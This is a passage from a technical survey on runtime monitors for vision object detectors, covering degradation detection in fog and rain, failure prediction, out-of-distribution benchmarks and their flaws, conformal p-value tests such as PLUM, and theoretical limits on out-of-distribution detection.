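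Becker and colleagues checked whether the types of damage that the monitor recognises easily also harm detection. Across 24 types at five levels, the AUROC and the relative loss of mean average precision (mAP) had a rank correlation of 0.85, although the linear correlation was only 0.41. The monitor therefore tends to respond to harmful kinds of damage. But each of these 120 points is an average over a set of images, so the result does not show whether the monitor can identify which foggy images the detector will get wrong. The researchers describe the score as a warning about imaging conditions, not a prediction of failure.

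### Real snow, fog and rain

The monitor was less reliable in real weather. These tests used ID images of clear conditions and OOD images of heavy snow, dense fog or heavy rain from the same dataset. The table gives the AUROC for the monitor trained with and without artificial weather effects.

| Dataset and weather | Without artificial weather | With artificial weather |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% |
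| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0% | 88.5% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.3% | 95.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0% | 97.3% |

Training with artificial weather helped the monitor in every case, most of all in rain, but the results still vary widely between datasets. After this training, the monitor recognised heavy snow almost perfectly in DSERT-RoLL but ranked more than a quarter of the pairs in Seeing Through Fog in the wrong order. Scores on COCO photographs with artificial fog had been at least 98.7% at every severity, so such scores are a poor guide to how well a monitor will recognise real fog.

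These figures are also for the easier cases, because Becker and colleagues kept only images with obvious weather and removed by hand those in which, for example, the road was wet but no rain was visible. In light snow, the AUROC was 51% without artificial weather, no better than chance, and 81% with it. In light rain, the figures were 60% and 78%. The monitor is therefore weakest in light snow and rain, but a driver needs a warning while the weather is still getting worse.

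### Why confidence works in one test and fails in another

In the evaluation by Oksuz and colleagues, the average confidence of the top three boxes separated ID from OOD images with an AUROC of about 94%. The same kind of score reached an AUROC of only 53% to 78% on damaged images. The two results are compatible because the tests change different things. In the evaluation by Oksuz and colleagues, every ID image contained an object of a known class and no OOD image did. Confidence is well suited to that task because a high score is good evidence that such an object is present.

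In the degradation test, the damaged images show the same objects as the clean ones, but less clearly, so the scores depend heavily on what each image contains. For example, a clean photograph of one distant cyclist might produce boxes with scores of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, for an average uncertainty of 0.75. A slightly blurred photograph of three large cars might produce scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, for an average uncertainty of 0.12. Judged by confidence, the clean image would look far more suspicious. The task becomes similar to recognising that objects are absent only when the damage is severe enough to hide them, which is also where confidence did best.

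The two evaluations also require different decisions about mildly or moderately corrupted images. Oksuz and colleagues want the detector to accept these images and keep working, whereas Becker and colleagues expect the monitor to flag every damaged image. A threshold that perfectly separated clean images from mildly damaged ones would therefore fail Oksuz and colleagues' evaluation. Neither evaluation measures whether the detector's boxes on a particular image were correct.

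Confidence is least informative when the detector returns no boxes. The road may be empty, or glare may be hiding what is on it. A monitor based on box scores must either accept both images or reject both. A degradation score does not depend on the boxes, so in principle it could accept the clear, empty road and reject the image full of glare. It would not help when the detector misses a pedestrian in a sharp image.

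### Predicting missed people

A monitor can also learn from the detector's mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to predict whether a detector has missed a person. They ran the YOLOv8 detector on COCO photographs of people and labelled each image "safe" if the detector found everyone and "unsafe" otherwise. A person counted as found if a box with a confidence of at least 0.5 matched them with an IoU of at least 0.5.

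The monitor compares two descriptions of each image, one from YOLOv8's internal features and one from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. It converts each description into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. The idea is that DINO may represent things in the scene that the detector's features do not, such as a half-hidden figure.

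The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejected 5% of safe images in a validation set, and kept it unchanged for all tests. They compared the monitor with GRAM, KNN and ViM, three methods for recognising unusual inputs, which used the same detector's features. The table gives the share of people that the detector found in all images and in only the images each method accepted.

| Test images | All images | Accepted by failure predictor | Accepted by best of GRAM, KNN and ViM |
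|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Average of six unusual domains | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the failure predictor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 54.3% for KNN and 52.5% for GRAM. In Becker and colleagues' tests, which used a different detector, KNN and GRAM recognised the most severely damaged images with AUROCs of 79% and 86%. These two methods can therefore recognise unusual images, but they are almost no help in predicting which ordinary photographs the detector will get wrong.

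The failure predictor has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled mistakes, while the other three methods saw only safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and tested methods trained on the same labels. A classifier that used only DINO's description reached 69.1%. One that used both descriptions, with an ordinary output layer instead of the angle, reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the labels with the detector's features, and measuring an angle adds less than one percentage point.

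Some of it may also come from recognising crowds. The COCO test images show four people on average. If its errors were independent, a detector with a 64% chance of finding each person would miss someone in 36% of images with one person but in 83% of images with four. Rejecting crowded images would then raise the share of people found in the accepted ones. This may be sensible, but the system would still need another way to avoid the people in the rejected images.

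The results are much weaker on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, the detector still missed 29% of the people in accepted images. The paper's conclusion reports a recall of 85% on both ordinary and novel images, but its results table gives an average of 34.2% for the novel ones.

The monitor accepted pictures of tattoos in which the detector found only 12% of the people, so the two descriptions can evidently agree closely even when the detector is failing. This also counts against a safety argument for the design. Zimmermann and colleagues expect an input that is new to either network to produce a large angle and be rejected by default, because two unrelated lists of 64 numbers are almost certain to lie at nearly a right angle.

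### Three monitors for a landing aid

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on the same runway detector and judged each by the detector's errors. The first, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor, is the approach-cone check described earlier, which uses the aircraft's position and attitude. The second detects images unlike the training data. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these values falls in an extreme range that was rare in training.

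The third is a model-scope monitor, which looks for signs that an input is outside the range the detector handles correctly. For each box the detector draws, the monitor takes the values from the network's last layer before the output and compares them with those recorded for correct detections in training. The recorded values are grouped into clusters, each with a minimum and maximum for every value. If the new values don't fit within any cluster's ranges, the monitor rejects the image.

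An image counts as an error if it has any false or missed runway box at an IoU of 0.7. The table gives the results on the 2,212 ordinary test images, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate in rejected images | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD (approach cone) | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unusual image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
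| Model scope | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would give an error rate of about 20% in both groups. The first two monitors barely improve on that. The model-scope monitor is clearly better, but it catches only a fifth of all errors.

The three monitors together catch 48% of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement one another. However, the combination rejects 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. If the three monitors each caught the same share of errors as they do now but worked independently, together they would catch about 51%, slightly more than they did in the experiment. The combination leaves almost the same error rate in accepted images as the model-scope monitor alone, but rejects nearly four times as many images.

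The ranking reverses when the images are corrupted. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, and the table gives four of the 15 results alongside those for ordinary images.

| Test images | Images with an error | Rejected for image properties | Rejected by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 19% | 11% |
| Heaviest fog | 29% | 95% | 17% |
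| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Lightest pixel noise | 32% | almost 100% | 15% |
| Strongest pixel noise | 82% | 100% | 13% |

In the heaviest fog, the simple check of image properties rejected nearly every image, including about 94% of those on which the detector was right. This is a serious drawback if the aim is only to catch errors. But fog lies outside this study's ODD, so the check in effect enforced the weather condition that the ODD monitor could not check.

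The check failed on frosted blur. At the medium level, the detector's error rate was almost double that on ordinary images, yet the check rejected the same share of images as before. This blur may leave brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges while hiding details that the detector needs.

The model-scope monitor failed most severely where the detector did. Under the strongest noise, it accepted 87% of the images, and the detector was wrong on almost nine in ten of those. Dario and colleagues explain that a disturbance to the detector can also disturb a monitor that relies on it. A simpler reason may be that the monitor examines only the boxes that the detector draws, so it has nothing to check if the noise leaves no boxes. Becker and colleagues also use the detector's features, but avoid this problem by taking them from the whole image and training on damaged examples.

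Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence, with the position and image-property checks before the detector and the model-scope check after it. They conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

### An investigation of reduced visibility on the road

An investigation of Tesla by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns a monitor of this kind in cars already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, relies only on cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software at that time to recognise degraded camera performance.

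When NHTSA opened the case in October 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and redefined the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. It is also examining six incidents besides the nine crashes described earlier.

The crashes show why an empty output can be dangerous. In additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the warning was again missing or late, and each time FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Neither the detections nor the monitor gave the driver a timely reason to brake.

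The crashes do not show how often the monitor works, because the sample excludes false alarms and drives on which it gave a timely warning and no crash followed. Tesla also told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes uniformly, so the count may be too low.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures on two versions of the visibility monitor (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It requested the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions by the two versions, their thresholds, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training and test data. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it appears and then to issue the alert.

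NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A monitor that correctly recognises fog will not help if the driver does not notice the alert.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no reports of a recall or of the investigation closing.

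## Recognising objects the detector was not trained on

A check for fog or blur will accept a sharp, sunny photograph of a giraffe. But a detector trained on horses and not giraffes can still label the giraffe a horse or draw no box around it.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector labelling a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The detector had been trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and giraffes are not among them. Training rewards a detector for telling horses from cows, dogs and background. Long legs and a long face may be enough for that, and a giraffe has both. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with three clusters of points in a plane. A classifier trained to separate the clusters also gives confident labels to points far from all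 three, because no training data constrain it there.

The missing box results from training too. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector also learns to ignore everything outside the known classes. If a giraffe looks more like background than like a horse, the confidence threshold may remove every box around it.

A monitor that tests individual boxes can correct the wrong label by marking the "horse" as unknown, but it has nothing to test if the detector draws no box. Oksuz and colleagues judged whole images because it is hard to define which boxes are OOD. Most research on unknown objects tests boxes anyway, because one street image can contain both a car and a deer.

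### The VOS benchmark

Most of these studies use a benchmark that Du and colleagues introduced with their method, VOS (virtual outlier synthesis). The known classes are those of PASCAL VOC for one detector and of the driving dataset BDD100K for another. For unknown objects, the researchers took images from two large photo collections, COCO and OpenImages, and checked by hand that the images contained no objects from the known classes.

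The benchmark labels each box by the dataset its image came from, regardless of what the box contains. Every box on a test image from the detector's own dataset counts as ID, and every box on a COCO or OpenImages image counts as OOD. AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a monitor's scores separate the two groups.

VOS retrains the detector with artificial unknowns. It fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the features of each known class in the network's second-to-last layer. It then samples points from the sparse outer regions of these distributions and trains the detector to give them high uncertainty. With PASCAL VOC as the known data, Du and colleagues reported an AUROC of 88.7% on COCO and 85.2% on OpenImages. The energy score, which needs no retraining, reached 83.7% and 83.0%.

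### Faults in the benchmark

The hand check missed many known objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD sets belong to known classes, such as cars. If a monitor correctly accepts one of these cars, the benchmark counts a false acceptance. In the worst-affected set, a perfect monitor would therefore appear to accept about one unknown object in eight.

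Montoya and colleagues counted 106 OOD images that show people or parts of people and 142 that show dining tables, a PASCAL VOC class. The tables were easy to miss because the labels listed only the spoons, glasses and food on them.

The ID images have the opposite fault, since some show unlabelled camels and penguins. If the detector calls a camel a horse and the monitor rejects the box, the benchmark counts this as a false rejection. The threshold has to accept 95% of the boxes on ID images, so these boxes loosen it. Wu and colleagues show that the looser threshold makes the monitor worse at rejecting real unknowns.

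A monitor can also score well on this benchmark, as on Oksuz and colleagues' driving test, by recognising which dataset an image comes from. *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, 2023) removed this clue by taking both known and unknown objects from COCO, although the detector had still learned its classes from PASCAL VOC. The table gives the AUROC in each test.

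| Monitor | Known objects from PASCAL VOC, unknown from COCO | Both from COCO |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 87.5% | 74.4% |
| Highest class probability | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Highest raw class score | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| Energy score | 77.6% | 76.0% |

VOS scored nine points higher than the highest class probability in the usual test, but only 0.3 points higher when both sets came from COCO. It also fell below the two other simple scores, and its FPR95 rose from 49% to 82%.

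The clue from the dataset may not explain the whole drop. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing the known objects from PASCAL VOC with objects of the same classes from COCO and counting only correct detections. The AUROC of VOS changed by 0.1 points, but the AUROC of SAFE, a small network that takes the features of an unmodified detector as input, fell by 28 points. The two studies selected their boxes differently, so some of the drop that Caldarella and colleagues found may come from harder objects.

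### Unknown objects that receive no box

AUROC and FPR95 use only the boxes the detector draws. When Montoya and colleagues ran the BDD100K detector on the benchmark's OpenImages set, 59% of the images had no box above the confidence threshold. Published results for that set therefore describe only about four images in ten.

Their revised benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan, has 7,767 images, which they checked by hand for known objects. For PASCAL VOC, it separates "near" unknowns, which resemble a known class (zebras, bears, foxes), from "far" ones, which don't. They call the unknowns for BDD100K "farther", because photographs from COCO and OpenImages differ even more from driving images.

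The benchmark also compares each box with the labelled unknown objects. An object counts as found if a box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and the monitor marks that box as unknown. If the monitor accepts the box, the object counts as mistaken for a known class. The remaining objects have no matching box. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN on COCO images, in each case using the monitor with the highest AUROC among those that don't require retraining the detector.

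| Unknown objects | AUROC | Marked as unknown | Mistaken for a known class | No matching box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (PASCAL VOC) | 87.4% | 26% | 14% | 60% |
| Far (PASCAL VOC) | 84.5% | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| Farther (BDD100K) | 96.6% | 4% | 1% | 95% |

The highest AUROC is in the row where the detector missed the most objects. The monitor there was right about nearly all the boxes it received, but it received boxes for only one in 20 unknown objects. Objects that resemble a known class are more likely to get a box and more likely to get a wrong label.

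Other detectors miss fewer objects. On the same "farther" images, the transformer RT-DETR, with a monitor based on its internal features, flagged 25% of the unknown objects as unknown and misclassified only 0.2% as known classes. Averaged over detectors, monitors found about 14% of near objects. For farther objects, monitors that used the detector's output found about 3%, and those that used internal features found about 9%.

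These results are probably weak evidence of the danger on a road. The "farther" images are ordinary photographs with no people or vehicles, and a driving detector that ignores a pizza does no harm. Ignoring a deer in front of a car could be dangerous, but the benchmark never places unknown objects in road scenes. It also can't count unknown objects that nobody labelled.

Lowering the confidence threshold would give the monitor more boxes to test, but more of them would contain no object. Open-set object detection, a related field, adds an "unknown" class during training so that the detector learns to find objects outside its known classes.

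Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach and fine-tuned detectors to treat unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones as background. This reduced false detections on unknown objects by 91% for a YOLO detector trained on BDD100K. However, the detector then outputs no box for an object it would otherwise have mislabelled. That helps if the main problem is braking for harmless objects, but a car that has to avoid a deer is better off with a box labelled "pedestrian" than with no box.

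### Conformal p-values

For the boxes that do exist, the system needs a threshold, and the threshold determines how many known objects it wrongly rejects. Conformal p-values limit that number. Engineers first score n reference boxes that contain objects of known classes, with higher scores for more typical objects. The p-value of a new box with score S is

p = (1 + number of reference scores no higher than S) / (n + 1).

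If two of 99 reference boxes score no higher than the new one, p is 3/100, or 0.03. The system rejects a box as unknown when p is at most α, so it rejects this one at α = 0.05. The p-value means that only about 3% of known objects would score this low, not that the object has a 3% chance of being known.

The proof applies the rank argument behind conformal margins to the lowest scores. Suppose the new box contains a known object, its score is exchangeable with the reference scores, and no two scores are equal. The p-value is then the new score's rank among all n + 1 scores, counted from the lowest, divided by n + 1. The system rejects the box only if that rank is at most l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. Every rank is equally likely, so this happens with probability l/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties can only make a rejection less likely.

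The bound limits only how often the monitor wrongly rejects known objects. It holds for any score, even one that cannot distinguish known objects from unknown ones. At α = 0.05, a monitor that scored boxes at random would reject about 5% of known objects, but also only about 5% of unknown ones.

A strict α also requires enough reference boxes. With n reference boxes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a system with fewer than 99 can never reject anything at α = 0.01.

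### Why box size matters

The bound applies to the average over all boxes, so false rejections can still be concentrated in one kind of box. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the score is an object's distance from the known classes. In small boxes, known objects have an average distance of 10 and unknown ones 12. In large boxes, the averages are 0 and 2. The standard deviation is always 1, and small and large boxes are equally common.

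For boxes of the same size, the unknown object has the larger distance in 92% of pairs. A monitor that ignores size also has to compare small boxes with large ones:

- In half of all pairs, the two boxes have the same size, and the order is right 92% of the time.
- In a quarter, a small unknown object (about 12) meets a large known one (about 0), and the order is almost always right.
- In the last quarter, a large unknown object (about 2) meets a small known one (about 10), and the order is almost always wrong.

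The AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or about 71%. A single distance threshold of 11.28 would accept 95% of known objects. It would reject 10% of the known objects in small boxes and almost none in large ones, but it would also accept almost every unknown object in a large box.

Giving each box a p-value based only on reference boxes of the same size solves both problems. The AUROC rises to 92%, and the false rejection rate is 5% for each size.

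### How PLUM tests a box

Lee and colleagues' method, PLUM, applies this idea to a trained detector without changing it. It uses features from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that processes the whole image before other layers detect the known classes. For each box, PLUM averages these features over a 7-by-7 grid inside the box and scales the resulting 2,048-number vector to length 1.

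It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from this list to the average list for each known class and keeps the smallest. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where known objects vary little. The averages come from the detector's own boxes on half of the training images.

Next, PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups by size (four levels) and by whether they touch the image border. A box at the border often shows only part of an object, so even a known object can look unusual. Within each group, PLUM fits a straight line to correct for the remaining effect of size, using another quarter of the training images. The boxes in the last quarter serve as references. The new box's p-value comes from its rank among the references in its own group. The giraffe that the detector labelled a horse got a p-value of 0.002, and a real horse got 0.92.

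The choice of layer matters because later layers serve only to recognise the known classes and may discard information that distinguishes an unknown giraffe from a known horse. With PASCAL VOC as the known data, the average AUROC was 93% at the last backbone stage. It fell to 82% in the next part of the network, the feature pyramid, and to 60% in the first layer of the part that classifies boxes.

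The table compares PLUM with VOS and SAFE on the original benchmark, using Faster R-CNN.

| Known data | OOD images | AUROC, VOS | AUROC, SAFE | AUROC, PLUM | FPR95, PLUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 89.6% | 78.6% | 91.5% | 44% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 85.7% | 90.7% | 94.5% | 29% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 86.5% | 92.0% | 95.1% | 24% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 88.7% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 14% |

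PLUM had the highest AUROC in all four tests among the methods the study compared, none of which uses an external model. It still accepted 44% of the OOD boxes in the hardest test. One of its failures was on a zebra that looked like a horse.

Ranking within groups also made the false rejection rate much more even across groups. With a single ranking for all boxes at α = 0.05, the rate ranged from 0.05% to 20.1% on PASCAL VOC and from 0% to 36.6% on BDD100K. PLUM narrowed these ranges to 0.8–7.5% and 2.6–5.8%. Grouping by size alone was not enough on BDD100K, where one group still had a rate of 36.2%.

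Compared with a single ranking, PLUM's grouping raised the AUROC from 74.2% to 93.0% on PASCAL VOC, but only from 94.4% to 96.3% on BDD100K. With another detector, Deformable DETR, the grouping lowered the AUROC on BDD100K from 95.8% to 94.4%. About a third of this detector's boxes on the OOD images touched the image border, compared with 3% on the driving images, so treating border contact as a sign of an unknown object had raised the single ranking's AUROC. This difference comes from how people framed the photographs, so a monitor on the road could not rely on it.

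### Testing PLUM's guarantee

PLUM's reference boxes come from images on which the detector was trained, so they need not be exchangeable with boxes on new images. If the network represents training objects more neatly than new ones, known objects in new images will look unusual and the system will reject too many of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked for it on the datasets' validation images. At α = 0.05, the overall false rejection rate was 4.9% on PASCAL VOC and 5.0% on BDD100K.

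They also prove that, for any reference boxes, the false rejection rate is at most α + δ. Here δ is the largest amount, across all low scores, by which the share of new known boxes below a score exceeds the share of reference boxes below it. In the worst group, δ was 5.2 percentage points, compared with 49 for a single ranking. However, measuring δ requires known boxes from the conditions in which the system will operate. The validation images come from the same datasets as the training images, so δ could be much larger in fog, where a car may look quite unlike the reference cars.

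The reference boxes may also include some unknown objects, because PLUM uses the detector's boxes without checking the labels. If the detector classified a camel as a horse in a training image, that box becomes a reference. A few such boxes would raise the p-values of other unknown objects and make them harder to reject.

PLUM also treats boxes in the same image as independent, although poor light can affect them all, so false rejections might cluster in a few images. Even if the boxes were independent, a 5% false rejection rate would mean that the system wrongly rejects at least one known object in 64% of street images that contain 20 of them. Dividing α by 20 would reduce this to at most 5%, but each group would then need at least 399 reference boxes, and the system would accept more unknown objects. In BDD100K, the groups with the largest boxes have only 68 and 97 reference boxes.

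Finally, the researchers checked whether PLUM responds to the object or to the rest of the image. For each detection, they placed a box of the same size on an empty part of the same image. A monitor that responds only to objects should not distinguish boxes in ID images from those in OOD images, so its AUROC should be 50%. PLUM's AUROC was within six points of 50% in three of the four tests, but it reached 73.5% with PASCAL VOC and OpenImages.

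Differences between the two photo collections therefore probably account for some of the 94.5% in that test. The 91.5% on COCO is more credible, especially since it barely changed when the known objects also came from COCO. SAFE did far worse on this check, with results up to 44 points from 50%.

### Asking a larger model

Other recent methods use a large pretrained model to check the detector's output. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, which finds whatever objects a text prompt names. If the detector labels a box "horse", the system prompts SAM3 with that word and accepts the box if SAM3 finds a horse in roughly the same place, with an IoU of at least 0.2 and a high enough score. SAM3 has learned far more kinds of object than the detector, so it is less likely to mistake a giraffe for a horse.

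With PASCAL VOC as the known data, the method reached an AUROC of 97.5% on COCO and 94.6% on OpenImages. PLUM, using the same type of detector (Deformable DETR), reached 90.7% and 95.1%. With BDD100K as the known data, the method reached 98.5% and 98.4%, and PLUM reached 93.0% and 95.8%. The comparison is only approximate because Görnhardt and colleagues used the first 200 or 400 images of each dataset in their main test.

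The extra model takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which is a long time for a moving car. PLUM reuses features that the detector has already computed. An earlier method, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting* (2026), uses an image generator to redraw the object as the predicted class and checks how closely the result matches the original. It takes at least 0.48 seconds per image.

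The loose overlap rule could cause errors when known and unknown objects are close together. If a horse is next to the giraffe, SAM3's box around the horse might overlap the detector's box around the giraffe enough to confirm the wrong label. The benchmark rarely tests this case because its OOD images are supposed to contain no known objects.

SAM3-O2D2 has no bound on false rejections, but engineers could add one by converting SAM3's scores into conformal p-values. The system also needs the detector to draw a box first. In 37% to 76% of the OOD images, depending on the datasets, the detector reported no objects, so the system never used SAM3.

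## Whether coverage can be turned into reliable abstention

Suppose a detector's conformal margins contain 90% of detected objects in clear daylight, and the car then drives into fog. The coverage guarantee does not make the system refuse the foggy images, whichever detector or conformal method the engineers chose.

Coverage is an average over the distribution that produced the calibration images. Images from outside the validated conditions do not come from that distribution, so coverage does not limit the errors on them.

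The guarantee also does not involve deciding whether to accept or refuse an input. A conformal method returns a widened box or a set of labels for every input, and it meets its coverage target even if the system never refuses one.

Adding foggy images to the calibration set widens the validated conditions, but the system still cannot recognise inputs outside them.

Conformal tests such as PLUM add the missing decision about whether to abstain, but they limit only the rate of false rejections. The rate of false acceptances depends on how unknown inputs score, and a reference set of known objects contains no information about that.

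### Why false acceptance has no general bound

Any test that accepts some inputs will have a false acceptance rate of 100% if all the unusual inputs a car meets are among those it accepts, even though its false rejection rate stays at 5%.

Lee and colleagues' experiments show how widely false acceptance can vary at a fixed rate of false rejection. With PASCAL VOC as the known data and a threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes, PLUM accepted 36.7% of unknown boxes, averaged over the two OOD sets. When the features came instead from the first layer of the network's box classifier, with the rest of the method unchanged, it accepted 96.7%. That version therefore rejected a smaller share of unknown boxes (3.3%) than of known ones (5%). The proof of the false rejection bound applies equally to both versions.

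PLUM's grouping by size makes false rejections more even across box sizes, but its ability to recognise unknown objects still varies with size. For boxes away from the image border in COCO images, its AUROC was 84.8% for the smallest boxes and 94.2% for boxes two size levels larger.

Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026), in *Conformal C2ST*, also found that a guarantee can hold when the score is uninformative. They studied a test of whether two collections of data have the same distribution, whose false alarm bound holds for any score. In one example, they rotated the score's decision boundary to a right angle from the best one, which made the scores in the two collections indistinguishable. The test then detected the real difference in only 5% of cases, the same as its false alarm rate.

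Even the bound on false rejection holds only on average over possible reference sets. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, cite work by Bates and colleagues on testing for outliers with conformal p-values, and note that p-values from a particular reference set may not be uniform on new inputs of the known kind. Statisticians can correct for this, but the corrections still concern only inputs of that kind.

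### When unusual inputs are learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to recognise OOD inputs from ID examples alone. They considered a family of situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for the family if, as the training data grow, one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of decision rules can achieve. The same rate must hold for every situation in the family.

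Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable across all possible pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data if the detector's class of decision rules contains at least two that accept different inputs. The difficulty arises when the two distributions overlap, because the best decision about an image that could come from either depends on how common it is in each, and in-distribution examples show only one of those frequencies.

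Ruling out overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable for the family of all non-overlapping situations if three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, the class contains at least one rule that rejects it.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a rule in the class can accept.

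For fully connected neural networks, detection in this family is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Strictly speaking, digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values, but even a colour image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10⁷²² possible versions. If the number of inputs is finite, there is one known class, and the learner's set of rules meets the first condition above and includes the rule that accepts everything, then that set must also contain almost every possible rule for detection to be learnable.

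Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of accepting or rejecting them does not avoid the problem. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. The theorems concern a single algorithm that must cope with every situation in a family, so they do not show that a particular monitor will fail in fog.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that some situations may need far more data than others. Even under this definition, detection isn't guaranteed to be learnable when in-distribution (ID) and OOD inputs don't overlap, whatever rules the algorithm can use. But it becomes learnable if the ID and OOD inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart.

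The learner then accepts an input only if no situation that fits the examples would make it OOD. With a gap of τ, it accepts inputs within τ of a training example. False acceptance is zero, and false rejections become rarer as examples accumulate. A conformal test, by contrast, bounds false rejection but not false acceptance.

The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. If known images were spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube with sides 10τ long, covering it would take at least 5²⁰ examples, or about 95 trillion. For many hazards, a gap between known and unknown inputs is also doubtful. Fog thickens gradually, so some foggy images are almost identical to clear ones. Unknown objects may be better separated in a network's features, but PLUM accepted a zebra as a horse.

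### A thousand boxes

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 boxes, 900 around known objects and 100 around unknown ones. With 5% false rejection and 36.7% false acceptance, the monitor accepts 855 boxes around known objects and about 37 around unknown ones, for a total of about 892. It rejects the other 108 or so, including 45 around known objects that it should have accepted.

The monitor reduces the share of unknown objects among the boxes in use from 10% to about 4%. How useful it is depends heavily on how common unknown objects are:

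| Unknown boxes per 1,000 | Boxes accepted | Unknown share of accepted boxes | Boxes refused | Mistaken share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 944 | 0.4% | 56 | 89% |
| 100 | 892 | 4.1% | 108 | 42% |
| 400 | 717 | 20.5% | 283 | 11% |

The false rejection bound is the same in every row, so an engineer cannot use it to tell these situations apart. The table also unrealistically holds the false acceptance rate constant. If all 100 unknown objects in the middle row resembled the zebra that PLUM accepted, the monitor would accept all of them, and all 45 of its refusals would be mistaken.

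Accepting unknown objects also weakens any guarantee about labels. Of the 892 accepted boxes, 37 contain unknown objects, whose true class cannot be in any label set. If the label sets contain the true class for 99% of the known objects, only about 846 of the 892 sets, or 95%, are correct.

### Coverage after some inputs are refused

Refusing some inputs can raise or lower coverage on the rest. Suppose each image contains one detected object, overall coverage is 90%, and the system refuses 10% of the images. If coverage on the refused images was 50%, coverage on the accepted images rises to (90 − 0.1 × 50)/0.9, or 94.4%. If the boxes on the refused images always contained their objects, coverage on the accepted images falls to (90 − 10)/0.9, or 88.9%.

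In practice, abstention can lower coverage among the accepted boxes, because a system that refuses boxes with unusually wide margins may be discarding those most likely to contain their objects. The runway experiment also showed that a degradation monitor can refuse many foggy images on which the detector does well.

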